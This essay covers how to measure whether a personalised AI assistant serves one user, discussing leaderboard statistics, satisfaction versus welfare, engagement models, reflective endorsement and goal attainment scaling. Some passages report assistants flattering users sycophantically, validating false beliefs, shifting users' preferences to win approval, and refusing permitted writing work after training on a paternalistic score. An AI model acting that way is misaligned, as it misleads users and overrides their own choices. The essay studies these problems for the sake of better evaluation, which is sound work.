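# Measuring how well an AI assistant serves one particular user

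## What it means to measure service to one person

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Developers increasingly personalise assistants, which means adapting an assistant's behaviour to one user, either through stored information about that user or through training on their feedback. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now keep information about a user between sessions, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Personalisation is hard to judge because most tests of language models estimate how good a system is for people in general, while a person deciding whether to keep a personalised assistant wants to know how good it is for them.

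Suppose a nurse who works nights is studying for a pharmacology exam and can choose between two assistants. Assistant A gives long, warm, thorough explanations. Assistant B answers in three lines and then asks her a question. A company shows pairs of their answers to 1,000 raters, and 600 prefer A. The nurse, reading between patients, picks B nine times out of ten. The company's ranking correctly reflects what most raters like, but it is wrong for her. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) make the same point about length in *UXBench Pro*, a benchmark of user experience: one user may find a dense answer unnecessary while another values its completeness.

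### How evaluators rank assistants

For tasks with a right answer, evaluators write a benchmark, which is a set of problems with an answer key. They score each model by the share of problems it gets right and combine the scores across tasks. The same key works for every user because the right answer doesn't depend on who asks.

For everything else, evaluators collect opinions. On LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns all its visitors' votes into a single ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for converting pairwise contests into scores. The method gives each model one number. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

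P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the observed votes as likely as possible. A 60% share for assistant A corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Nothing in the formula stands for the person voting. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, regard this as the main conceptual flaw of the approach, since it treats every vote as if it came from the same "average" person.

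They illustrate the flaw with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ordering, chosen so that every pair of models splits the vote as it does in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c on top. If each person tries those three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first find only their three least favourite models. Collecting more votes would not reveal this difference, because pooling discards the record of which votes came from the same person, and the pooled totals are identical.

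The same loss occurs in ordinary rating averages. A user's rating of an assistant equals m + d, where m is the average over all users and d is this user's difference from it. The d's sum to zero across all users, so averaging cancels them out. On a five-point scale, A might average 4.2 and B 3.8. If the nurse's d is −1.5 for A and +0.7 for B, she rates A 2.7 and B 4.5. Recruiting more raters makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't reveal her d.

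Averaging only over people who resemble the user helps somewhat. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) presents evidence that rankings built within one language predict votes better than a global ranking does. Hong and colleagues describe each user in more detail, with seven traits that include age band, education and how readily the person clicks like or dislike. But a great many people are well-educated, critical, working-age city dwellers, and their average hides the same kind of difference on a smaller scale. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on a proactive assistant, takes a similar view: population data can identify the dimensions on which people commonly differ, but can't fully determine where a given user falls on them.

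Averages are informative about a single user where people agree, as they do that a wrong drug dose is bad. An evaluator who knows nothing about a user should probably start from the aggregate ranking of models, but how far to trust it depends on how much people differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that individual users' rankings often diverge from the aggregate.

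### How an assistant adapts to its user

Most people encounter personalisation through stored memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected accounts such as Gmail. A background process reads old conversations and revises what it has stored, so users don't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current system, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water. ChatGPT produces a generic shopping checklist without memory, but with memory it names a part that fits the diver's own camera, housing and flash units.

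Another route is to put a profile of the user in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The user may write the profile, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, or a developer may compile it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave people a long intake survey and had a language model turn the answers into prose, so that a score of four out of five might become "often stays on task". Developers also have to decide how much the assistant should use such information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces two sets of instructions that differ on this. Under one, the assistant should leave out unrelated memories. Under the other, it should always look for a connection to what it knows about the user, so a nurse who asks for a bread recipe could get one with remarks about night shifts.

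Memory and profiles both work by adding relevant details to the prompt as text, leaving the underlying model unchanged. Training on the user's own ratings instead changes the model itself or a second model that steers it. The user compares pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer this user would pick. They then use its predictions to train the assistant or to choose among several drafts. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data for this training, since a personal reward model has to learn about each user from that user's few comparisons, while a pooled one can learn from everybody's. The system learns a small number of scoring patterns from all users and treats each user as a personal weighting of those patterns, so the user's comparisons only have to determine the weights. It also predicts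 how the user would judge answers they never rated, and trains on the confident predictions.

That kind of borrowing is reasonable in training but much less so in testing. A guess about the nurse can help build her assistant, but it can't count as evidence that the assistant serves her. Xu and colleagues therefore score their system on comparisons they held back from training.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalizing a model through a prompt forces developers to compress a long history and mostly guides surface behaviour, whereas training reaches deeper. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training needs a lot of data from each user and can overfit, so the model may mistake accidents of a few answers for lasting tastes.

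### One person as ground truth

Ground truth is the standard for judging whether a measurement is right. It is the answer key for a benchmark, the crowd for LMArena, and one person for a personalised assistant. Relying on one person creates four difficulties: that person supplies few data points, no second rater can correct her errors, an assistant can please her without helping her, and she changes as she uses the assistant.

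Data are scarce even for the most active users. Of the 13,383 people in the Chatbot Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 had voted 25 times or more. Their analysis covered 20 models, which make 190 possible pairs, so 25 votes leave most pairs untested. Even with only two assistants, 25 votes can point to the wrong one. If a user prefers B to A in 60% of cases, A will still get the majority of 25 votes about 15% of the time by chance. The nurse's nine-in-ten preference would show up quickly, but preferences between two good assistants are likely to be weaker. Gârbacea also points out that one person's preferences vary with task, urgency and expertise. What the nurse wants at four in the morning may therefore be a poor guide to what she wants on a free Sunday, and evaluating the two separately halves an already small sample.

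Errors are also harder to catch with only one user. When a crowd sets the standard, evaluators can check people's judgments against each other. Hong and colleagues sent every conversation in their benchmark to two independent reviewers, who agreed 97% of the time on whether the content was safe. If one reviewer makes a mistake, the disagreement reveals it. But if another nurse on the ward prefers A, that doesn't mean our nurse was wrong to choose B. According to the survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), only the target user can accurately judge whether a text fits their preferences and needs. Outsiders struggle even with the simpler task of recognising a person's writing. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023), trained annotators could tell a user's own text from a machine's version only about 70% of the time. Researchers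 who work from existing datasets often can't ask the user because, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) acknowledges, they have no access to the people who wrote the requests. The only remaining check is to ask the same user again, which can show that her answers are inconsistent but not which one was the mistake.

Even a perfectly consistent user can reward the wrong thing. Satisfaction is how the user rates the assistant or an answer, usually at or soon after the time of use. Welfare is how well the user's life goes for the user. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can raise satisfaction while leaving welfare flat or lowering it. Suppose the nurse submits a practice answer that contains a dangerous drug interaction. One assistant praises her grasp of the material and another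 points out the error. She may well rate the praise higher, since she can't mark an assistant down for missing a mistake she doesn't know she made. Sycophancy can also have effects beyond the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act generously in conflicts with others.

Flattery also wins good ratings from crowds, but the problem is worse with a single user because the same person's ratings are often used both to train the assistant and to evaluate it. If developers train an assistant on the nurse's thumbs-up clicks and then measure success by counting her later clicks, the count will rise whether the assistant has learned to teach her or to praise her. An expert in pharmacology could usefully check for the missed drug interaction, but there is no comparable expert on whether the nurse would have preferred a blunt answer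 or a gentle one.

Finally, a user's ratings can change simply because they have spent more time with the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. Ratings of its usefulness and competence rose from session to session, at much the same rate whether or not the assistant remembered anything about them. A developer who switched on memory for one user and compared her ratings on Monday and Friday could easily attribute to memory a rise that came from familiarity.

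Some changes in what a user wants are clearly good. As the nurse learns pharmacology, she will want less background and more hard cases, and an assistant that keeps answering as it did in week one will serve her less well. It is harder to say whether a change is good if, for instance, months with assistant B leave her impatient with any explanation longer than three lines. Change also makes the other difficulties harder to solve. Collecting enough votes from one person takes weeks, during which the early votes go out of date. When she reverses an earlier judgement, the evaluator has to work out whether she was careless once or has changed her mind.

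### Knowing, liking and being better off

Much confusion about personalised assistants comes from treating three questions as one: whether the assistant has accurate information about the user, whether the user likes it, and whether the user is better off.

Whether the assistant knows the user is the easiest part to test, because its responses can again be checked against known answers. The diver owns a particular camera, and ChatGPT either takes it into account or doesn't. OpenAI evaluates memory by checking whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows stated preferences (no meat dishes for a vegetarian) and keeps up with the passage of time, so that it stops recommending restaurants in Singapore once the trip is over. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% for the 2026 system. These are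 the company's own tests, and even a perfect score would show only that the right details reached the answer, not that the user wanted them there.

Satisfaction is whether the user likes the assistant, and only the user can report it. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, it didn't depend on how much information the assistant had about the user. Participants rated the two personalised assistants as far more personalised than the plain one, but no more useful or competent. Those ratings are group averages, so some participants may have gained from personalisation while others lost.

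Whether the user is better off is a question about welfare, and it's the hardest of the three. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and researchers usually fall back on questionnaires and call what they measure wellbeing. The question also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The nurse may pass her exam after two months with assistant B, but knowing whether B helped would require knowing how she'd have done with A or a textbook. No one can observe that, because she can't prepare again from the same starting point. Her own opinion is evidence, but she hasn't seen the alternative either.

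An assistant can do well on any one of the three and badly on the others. Assistant A might remember every drug the nurse has asked about and still bore her. A stranger's chatbot that knows nothing about her might get a five-star rating by flattering her. Assistant B might irritate her for weeks by asking her questions at four in the morning, but get her through the exam.

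## Deciding what counts as success

An evaluator must first define what it means for an assistant to serve a user. The evaluator can judge by what the user says about the assistant, what the user does (how much they use it, whether they keep using it, whether they pay), what happens to the user's goals and life, or what the user endorses on reflection. These criteria give different results often enough that choosing one can decide a comparison before anyone collects data.

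A student has eight weeks left to finish his master's thesis. One assistant turns his notes into finished chapters. Another asks what he is trying to argue, marks the paragraphs that don't help his argument and leaves the rewriting to him. Most people quickly form an opinion about which assistant serves him better, but that opinion is hard to defend without some view of what is good for a person.

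Philosophers group views about what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and desire theorists that it does so to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. All three views face objections. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it, which is hard for hedonists to explain. Desire theorists have to explain why people so often want things that make them miserable. Objective-list theories require someone to decide what belongs on the list, and that is usually not the person whose life is being judged.

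Different theories can use the same criterion. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both ask the student for a star rating, but the hedonist would treat it as evidence of how the evening felt, and the desire theorist as evidence of whether the student got what he wanted. The theory therefore determines what would show the rating to be wrong.

### What the user says

Only the student knows what it was like to work with the assistant, which is a good reason to ask him. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) defend self-reports against economists who believed that choices reveal everything worth knowing. They separate decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock by the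 next morning, so he uses both toasters equally often. Someone who watched only his choices would conclude that he has no preference, but his gasp when he is shocked shows that the two experiences differ a great deal.

People's reports depend on when someone asks. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants watched sixteen short film clips, some pleasant and some disgusting, and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. Their later overall ratings closely followed the average of the most intense moment and the final one, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers allowed for that average, a clip's length, either 45 seconds or two minutes, made almost no difference. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy showed the same pattern. In a further trial, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute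 longer for half of the 682 patients. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what came before, and those who received it rated the whole procedure more favourably.

People can therefore give a better rating to an episode that contained more pain. If conversations work the same way, a developer could raise the student's rating of a frustrating hour by adding a cheerful ending rather than by shortening the hour.

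One remedy is to collect reports during the episode and add them up, giving every moment the same weight. Kahneman and colleagues derive this rule from formal axioms, and Mitrouchev (2023) questions two of them in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*. Separability means, roughly, that a moment contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it, and time neutrality means that its timing doesn't matter. Both axioms look doubtful when a student is working on a thesis. An hour of confusion that ends with the student finding his argument seems worth more than an equally unpleasant hour that leads nowhere.

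Kahneman and colleagues also apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard. That standard suits an assistant that tells bedtime stories, but not one that helps the student, who didn't enrol to have pleasant evenings. He might give five stars to the assistant that hands him a chapter and three to the coach, and both ratings would accurately reflect how his evening went.

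Users may even approve of conversations that put them at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance because the assistant confirmed a persecution story or scripted every message to a partner. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, so users' approval gives little warning of distortion. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the finding doesn't prove that users liked those conversations because of the distortion.

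### What the user does

What users do can be better evidence of what they want than what they say, because acting takes more time or money. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and a desire theorist has good reason to like the idea. If a student gives an assistant five stars and never opens it again, the evaluator has evidence about what the student wants that the rating didn't provide.

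Machine-learning researchers usually turn choices into preferences with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

U(c) is how good the person expects option c to be, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model behind LMArena's ranking. If the student, at two in the morning, picks "write it for me" over "help me write it" nine times out of ten, the fitted value of "write it for me" is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

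The formula treats mistakes only as random noise around the person's true preference, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people make systematic ones. Tiredness pushes the student in the same direction every night, so more nights of data only make the wrong estimate more precise. The choices alone also can't establish whether he likes the options he picks more than the ones he rejects. If β and U both change sign, every probability stays the same, so a student with the opposite preferences who reliably picked what he liked least would produce an identical record.

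Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company that cares only about its users could still harm them by maximising use. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model the user has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever comes next, and a planning self decides whether continuing is worthwhile. The user receives items one after another. Kleinberg and colleagues have posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be an assistant's next answer. Four quantities describe a session:

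- v is the average value of an item to the planning self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would gain in the same time by doing something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the planning self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without making a decision.

At the start of a session the planning self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user would like to stop, but can't do so until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the two stretches together gives

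expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes sessions longer and leaves the user worse off. If the benefit would be negative, the planning self never opens the session. The results below use v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p (chance of being hooked) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
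| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, use is highest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing. A developer watching session length would see what looked like steady progress, and then the user would suddenly leave.

Now suppose the developer leaves p at 0 and makes the answers useful for longer, so that q rises to 0.9. Sessions again average ten items, but the user's benefit is 10. Neither the developer nor a well-meaning outsider could use the usage logs to tell this assistant from the one that leaves its user with no benefit.

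Some pull can increase the benefit, though, if more gripping answers are also more valuable. With v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls. These examples show what can happen under simplifying assumptions, such as that users correctly forecast their average gain from a visit. They are not an estimate of how often real assistants trap users.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking what behaviour means rather than ignoring it. A short survey can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also leave users happier with those sessions. A developer can ask people how long they had wanted to stay, or insert a suggested break and count how many leave at once. Return visits are also informative, because in the model the planning self decides whether to come back. For the same reason, renewing a subscription is probably better evidence than minutes of use, but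 it is coarse evidence because users may renew whether they gain a great deal or barely anything.

The student's behaviour is a poor guide to how well either tool serves him. He might spend forty hours with the coach and six with the writing assistant, so measuring time spent would favour the coach, largely because it is slower. He may well cancel either subscription the day after he submits, since his thesis will be finished.

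### What happens to the user's goals and life

The student came to the assistant for help with a thesis and a degree, so an evaluator could check whether he got them. Outcomes appeal to objective-list theorists, who count achievement as good in itself, and to many desire theorists, because the student wanted the degree. Outcomes are also harder to fake than ratings, since an assistant can get a good rating by flattering the student, but flattering him won't get him through an oral exam.

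The result depends on which outcomes count. The writing assistant may do better if the student's goal is a degree and nobody finds out, but it has done almost nothing for him if his goal is to learn to build a long argument. Sharma and colleagues offer a useful test for lost skills. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. A person who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars is therefore no less empowered. By the same test, the student loses little if he is going to manage a warehouse, but a lot if he hopes to do research.

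He may also have no settled answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values have no common scale. The student cares about relief from the deadline and about being able to write, and he may never have worked out how much of one he would trade for the other. If an evaluator makes him choose, he may give a preference that he formed only because he was asked.

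"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, instead of with the user's preferences. Everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. A good thesis supervisor comments on drafts but doesn't write them, and the university and the other students have an interest in keeping it that way. This seems to me the right way to settle what an assistant may do. It is less help in measuring how well an assistant serves one person, because two assistants could both meet these standards while only one of them helped a particular student.

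It is better to judge success by the student's own goals, which he states before he starts. Even then, as with the nurse's exam, we can't tell from the result alone whether the assistant was responsible for it.

### What the user endorses on reflection

Reflective endorsement is the approval a user gives after he has seen the relevant facts and consequences and had time to think. Using it as the measure of success leaves the judgment to the user but gives less weight to opinions he forms when tired, hurried or misinformed.

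According to the ideal-advisor theory, which the philosopher Peter Railton developed in the 1980s, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want their actual self to want. Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who understood this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

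The wording matters because the advisor is choosing what he would want for the student who has eight weeks, a pile of notes and no outline. If he were choosing for himself, he would have no use for either assistant, since a perfectly informed student would already know how to write the thesis.

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that such an advisor makes sense. To compare lives properly, the advisor would have to know each one from the inside, and Sobel argued that nobody can know them all that way at once. Someone who has lived a worldly life, for example, can't also know what it is like to live in a secluded community and never have known anything else. Having the advisor forget each life before sampling the next doesn't obviously help, because at the end they still have to compare memories of experiences they can no longer appreciate as they did at the time. Rosati asked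 why anyone should defer to this advisor. A person who had learned so much might have a different character and care about different things, in which case their approval would be more like a stranger's.

These objections seriously weaken the theory as a definition of welfare, but they matter much less when reflective endorsement is used as a measurement. An evaluator comparing two thesis assistants doesn't need someone who has lived every possible life. The student only needs to learn a few facts he lacked when he gave his star rating, and he remains recognisably himself after learning them. Rosati's worry returns, however, if the assistant has changed what he cares about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system could win approval by shifting the preferences of the person giving that approval.

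When users judge an assistant's help in hindsight, knowing the facts is as important as having had time to reflect, because a user who never learns that a belief was false can reflect on it for years and still approve. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which users had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had validated, for example by ending relationships. Most of those users still held the belief, and they gave thumbs-up more often than average. In contrast, users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant, and had come to see the words as not their own, often said they regretted it. Their ratings were well below average, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases.

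To elicit reflective endorsement from the student, an evaluator might first agree with him, before he starts, on the facts that would matter to him later, such as how many hours he spent and how he coped with the examiners' questions. Some weeks after he submits, the evaluator would show him those facts with an early draft, the final version and a sample of what the other assistant would have done with the same notes, then give him a few days to think. A person, or at least some system other than the assistant under test, would then ask whether he would want his earlier self, with the same deadline and worries, to have had the same kind of help. Reminding him of the deadline helps because he may have forgotten the panic once he has his degree. Asking him both before and after he learns his grade helps to separate his approval of the assistant from his pleasure at the result.

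The procedure is slow and yields perhaps two or three answers per user. The evaluator also chooses which facts to show, and showing mostly facts about the oral exam will favour the coach. Letting the student choose most of the facts in advance reduces the evaluator's influence but doesn't remove it.

### When the measure overrules the user

An evaluator who marks down an assistant that the user likes can fairly be accused of paternalism, which means overriding an adult's choice for his own good. Suppose the student works two jobs, has a sick mother, and needs the thesis only to start a job he has already been offered. An evaluator who scores the coach higher because struggling with prose builds character has replaced the student's values with his own. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that does this, even to help the user, risks disempowering him.

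An evaluator who records that the writing assistant did the student little good can argue that the student is still free to use it. This defence holds only while users can still choose the help they want. Developers train assistants on scores, and an assistant trained to maximise a score that favours coaching will sooner or later refuse to write, which overrules the student in practice.

A better defence is that treating a user's latest click as what they want isn't neutral either. The host who refills the snack bowl has sided with the guest's impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the planning self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is also a choice, and not always the right one, because some people plan too much and regret the evenings they didn't spend working.

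An evaluator should overrule a user's rating only on the basis of the user's own goals, set beforehand, or his own verdict once he has the facts. When either conflicts with the rating, the evaluator should report both. I would make an exception for emergencies, as Sharma and colleagues do when they put immediate safety ahead of empowerment for people in acute crisis. A university's ban on ghostwritten theses is different because it protects other students and anyone who relies on the degree, so the university can justify it without claiming to know what is good for the student using the assistant.

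### Turning goals into a score

Rehabilitation doctors have long needed to measure success for patients who want different things. Turner-Stokes points out in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation* that getting about independently in a wheelchair is a triumph for one patient and a failure for another. Goal Attainment Scaling, which dates from the 1960s, gives each patient personal goals and scores them all the same way.

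The patient and the clinical team agree on three or four goals and a review date. For each goal they describe the result they expect, which scores 0. They also describe results that would be somewhat better (+1), much better (+2), somewhat worse (−1) and much worse (−2). The patient's starting point usually scores −1. At the review date the team compares what happened with the descriptions and calculates

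T = 50 + 10·Σwx / √(0.7Σw² + 0.3(Σw)²)

where x is the result for a goal and w is its weight. The square root puts different sets of goals on a common scale. If each result has a standard deviation of 1 and any two results have a correlation of 0.3, the square root is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. Over many patients with realistic goals, T should then average 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

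Turner-Stokes describes a woman recovering from a stroke who wanted to reduce her shoulder pain, dress herself and drive again. Her score rose from 35.8 to 53.1. Driving still counted as −1 at the review, although she had passed her driving assessment and was only waiting for an adapted car. The score measures how far she met her goals, regardless of who or what was responsible.

Suppose the student could write his thesis twice, once with each assistant, although this is impossible in practice. He sets three goals in advance: to submit by the deadline, defend his argument in the oral exam, and write a new section without help afterwards.

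| | Coaching assistant | Writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Submit by the deadline | 0 | +2 |
| Defend the argument | +1 | −1 |
| Write a new section alone | +1 | −2 |
| T with equal weights | 59 | 45 |
| T with the deadline weighted 3 and the others 1 | 55 | 58 |

With equal weights, the coach's results sum to 2 and the square root is √(2.1 + 2.7), or about 2.19, so the coach scores 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59. If the student cares three times as much about the deadline as about either of the other goals, the writing assistant scores higher on the same results. Because the weights express how much each goal matters to him, he should set them himself before seeing any results.

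The original method weights each goal by its importance multiplied by its difficulty. According to King's College London, clinicians found that this had a perverse effect when patients missed their goals. A high weight magnifies failure as much as success, so missing a hard goal lowers a patient's score more than missing an easy one. Turner-Stokes reports that weighted and unweighted scores usually correlate closely and considers equal weights adequate. That is reasonable across a clinic, but in the student's case the weights reverse the ranking, so it would be better to keep his importance ratings and drop difficulty.

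Easy goals are a more serious problem, because a team that sets them will get high scores. Turner-Stokes checks for this by seeing whether the average over many patients stays near 50, but that check can't be applied to one student with three goals. If he scores 59, the assistant may have helped, or he may have expected too little of himself. Comparing two assistants against the same goals and levels reduces this problem, since low expectations then raise both scores.

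The single number also looks more exact than it is. Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, object that T-scores give a false impression of a standardised scale with equal steps. Going from −2 to −1 on the oral exam may not be worth as much to the student as going from 0 to +1 on the deadline. They also cite a review that found the scaling poorly done in published trials, even well-designed ones. It therefore makes sense to report the three results next to the total.

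Some of their advice applies directly. Only one thing should change from one level to the next, so the student's levels for writing on his own could vary the hours he needs or the help he gets, but not both. If he wants something unrealistic, such as a prize for the thesis, that can be +2 and an ordinary pass 0, so the scale includes his ambition without treating it as the expected result. Where possible, the scorer should not know which treatment the person received. A lecturer could read the section he wrote on his own and place it on the scale without knowing whether he had spent the spring with a coach or a ghostwriter.

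## Asking the user, and how consistently one person answers

A goal score like the student's is available only once, at the review date. An evaluator who wants to learn anything sooner has to ask the user. The user's answers depend on the assistant, but also on how and when the evaluator asks.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is a rating scale. The nurse reads an explanation of beta blockers and rates it from 1 to 5. This takes seconds and she has to read only one answer, so it fits into ordinary use. But people use the numbers differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tried to predict the ratings that 90 people gave to replies in their own conversations. Predictions improved a good deal when the system kept notes on each person's past scores, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person. When the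 nurse rates both assistants, her strictness affects both scores equally, unless her standards change between ratings, as they might if she rates one in March and the other in June.

In a blind pairwise choice, the method LMArena uses, the user picks the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which, so she doesn't have to decide what a rating of 4 means. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares direct choices with ratings, using experts' judgments of the aesthetic quality of images. On the same 612 pairs, the experts agreed with each other more when they chose directly than when the researchers inferred their choices from their ratings (0.373 against 0.306 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Because this measures agreement between different people, it is only indirect evidence that one person's choices are more consistent than her ratings. A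 choice alone also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was.

A user can also rank several assistants instead of choosing between two. Ranking four compares all six pairs at once, but misreading one answer can make several of those comparisons wrong.

Willingness to pay measures a user's preference in money. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the user states the most she would pay, a computer draws a random price, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her limit. Her limit affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to understate it.

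In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all these instruments on the same people. In each of four conversations, 530 participants talked to four unnamed models side by side. They then rated the models from 0 to 100, ranked them and named a weekly price, though nobody paid. Participants rated a model trained on their own earlier feedback 1.46 points higher than one trained on everybody's, but their rankings didn't distinguish between the two.

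Different instruments often ranked different models first. The highest-rated model was also given the highest price in 72.3% of cases. Behaviour, such as which model a participant wrote to first, matched stated preferences in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance. An evaluator who chooses the instrument after seeing the results can therefore often determine which model wins.

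Ratings, choices and prices all concern particular conversations. To see how an assistant fits into a user's day, researchers can send short surveys to the user's phone at random times, a method psychologists call experience sampling. The nurse might report how she feels and whether the assistant helped in the past hour. She answers while the episode is fresh in her memory, but she'll probably ignore the phone when the ward is busiest, and those hours may matter most. A later questionnaire doesn't interrupt her work and can cover consequences that weren't visible at the time, but it relies on memory, which is subject to the distortions that Kahneman and colleagues found.

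### What else moves the answer

Small changes in a question's wording change how people answer it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which first reply they preferred and, separately, which felt most personalised, and the two answers differed in about a fifth of trials. An evaluator who asks which reply felt most personalised and reports the answer as preference will be wrong about that often.

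Order also affects people's choices, and they don't notice it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason. The effect was much smaller in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where the model in the last position came top 28.6% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance. Evidence on speech is mixed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found little position bias among people judging spoken dialogues, while *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) warns that either-or choices between audio clips are especially prone to favour the more recent one. Randomising the order stops position from helping one assistant overall, but position still adds noise to each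 choice.

People tend to prefer longer answers. In *PRISM-X*, every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of winning by 1.57. The size of the effect varies between groups. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where the longer answer won 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. The extra length may not make an answer more useful. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but no better on safety.

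*Skewed Score* (2025) describes a way to estimate how strongly length affects each judge. In its simplest form, for one person,

log-odds of choosing B = b + λ × (length of B − length of A)

where b is her preference for B when the lengths are equal and λ is the pull of length. With a crowd, evaluators usually treat λ as a bias to remove. With one user it might be a bias or a taste. The nurse's λ is probably negative because she reads between patients, and correcting for it would delete the very thing that makes assistant B suit her.

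A user's mood can make her answers inconsistent too. After a bad shift, she might rate every answer a point lower. That would distort a comparison between Monday's rating of answer A and Thursday's rating of answer B, but not a choice between two answers shown together. Tiredness can also change which answer she wants, and then her choice accurately reflects what she wants at that time. If the evaluator asks about her mood before showing her the answers, they can check whether her preference depends on it.

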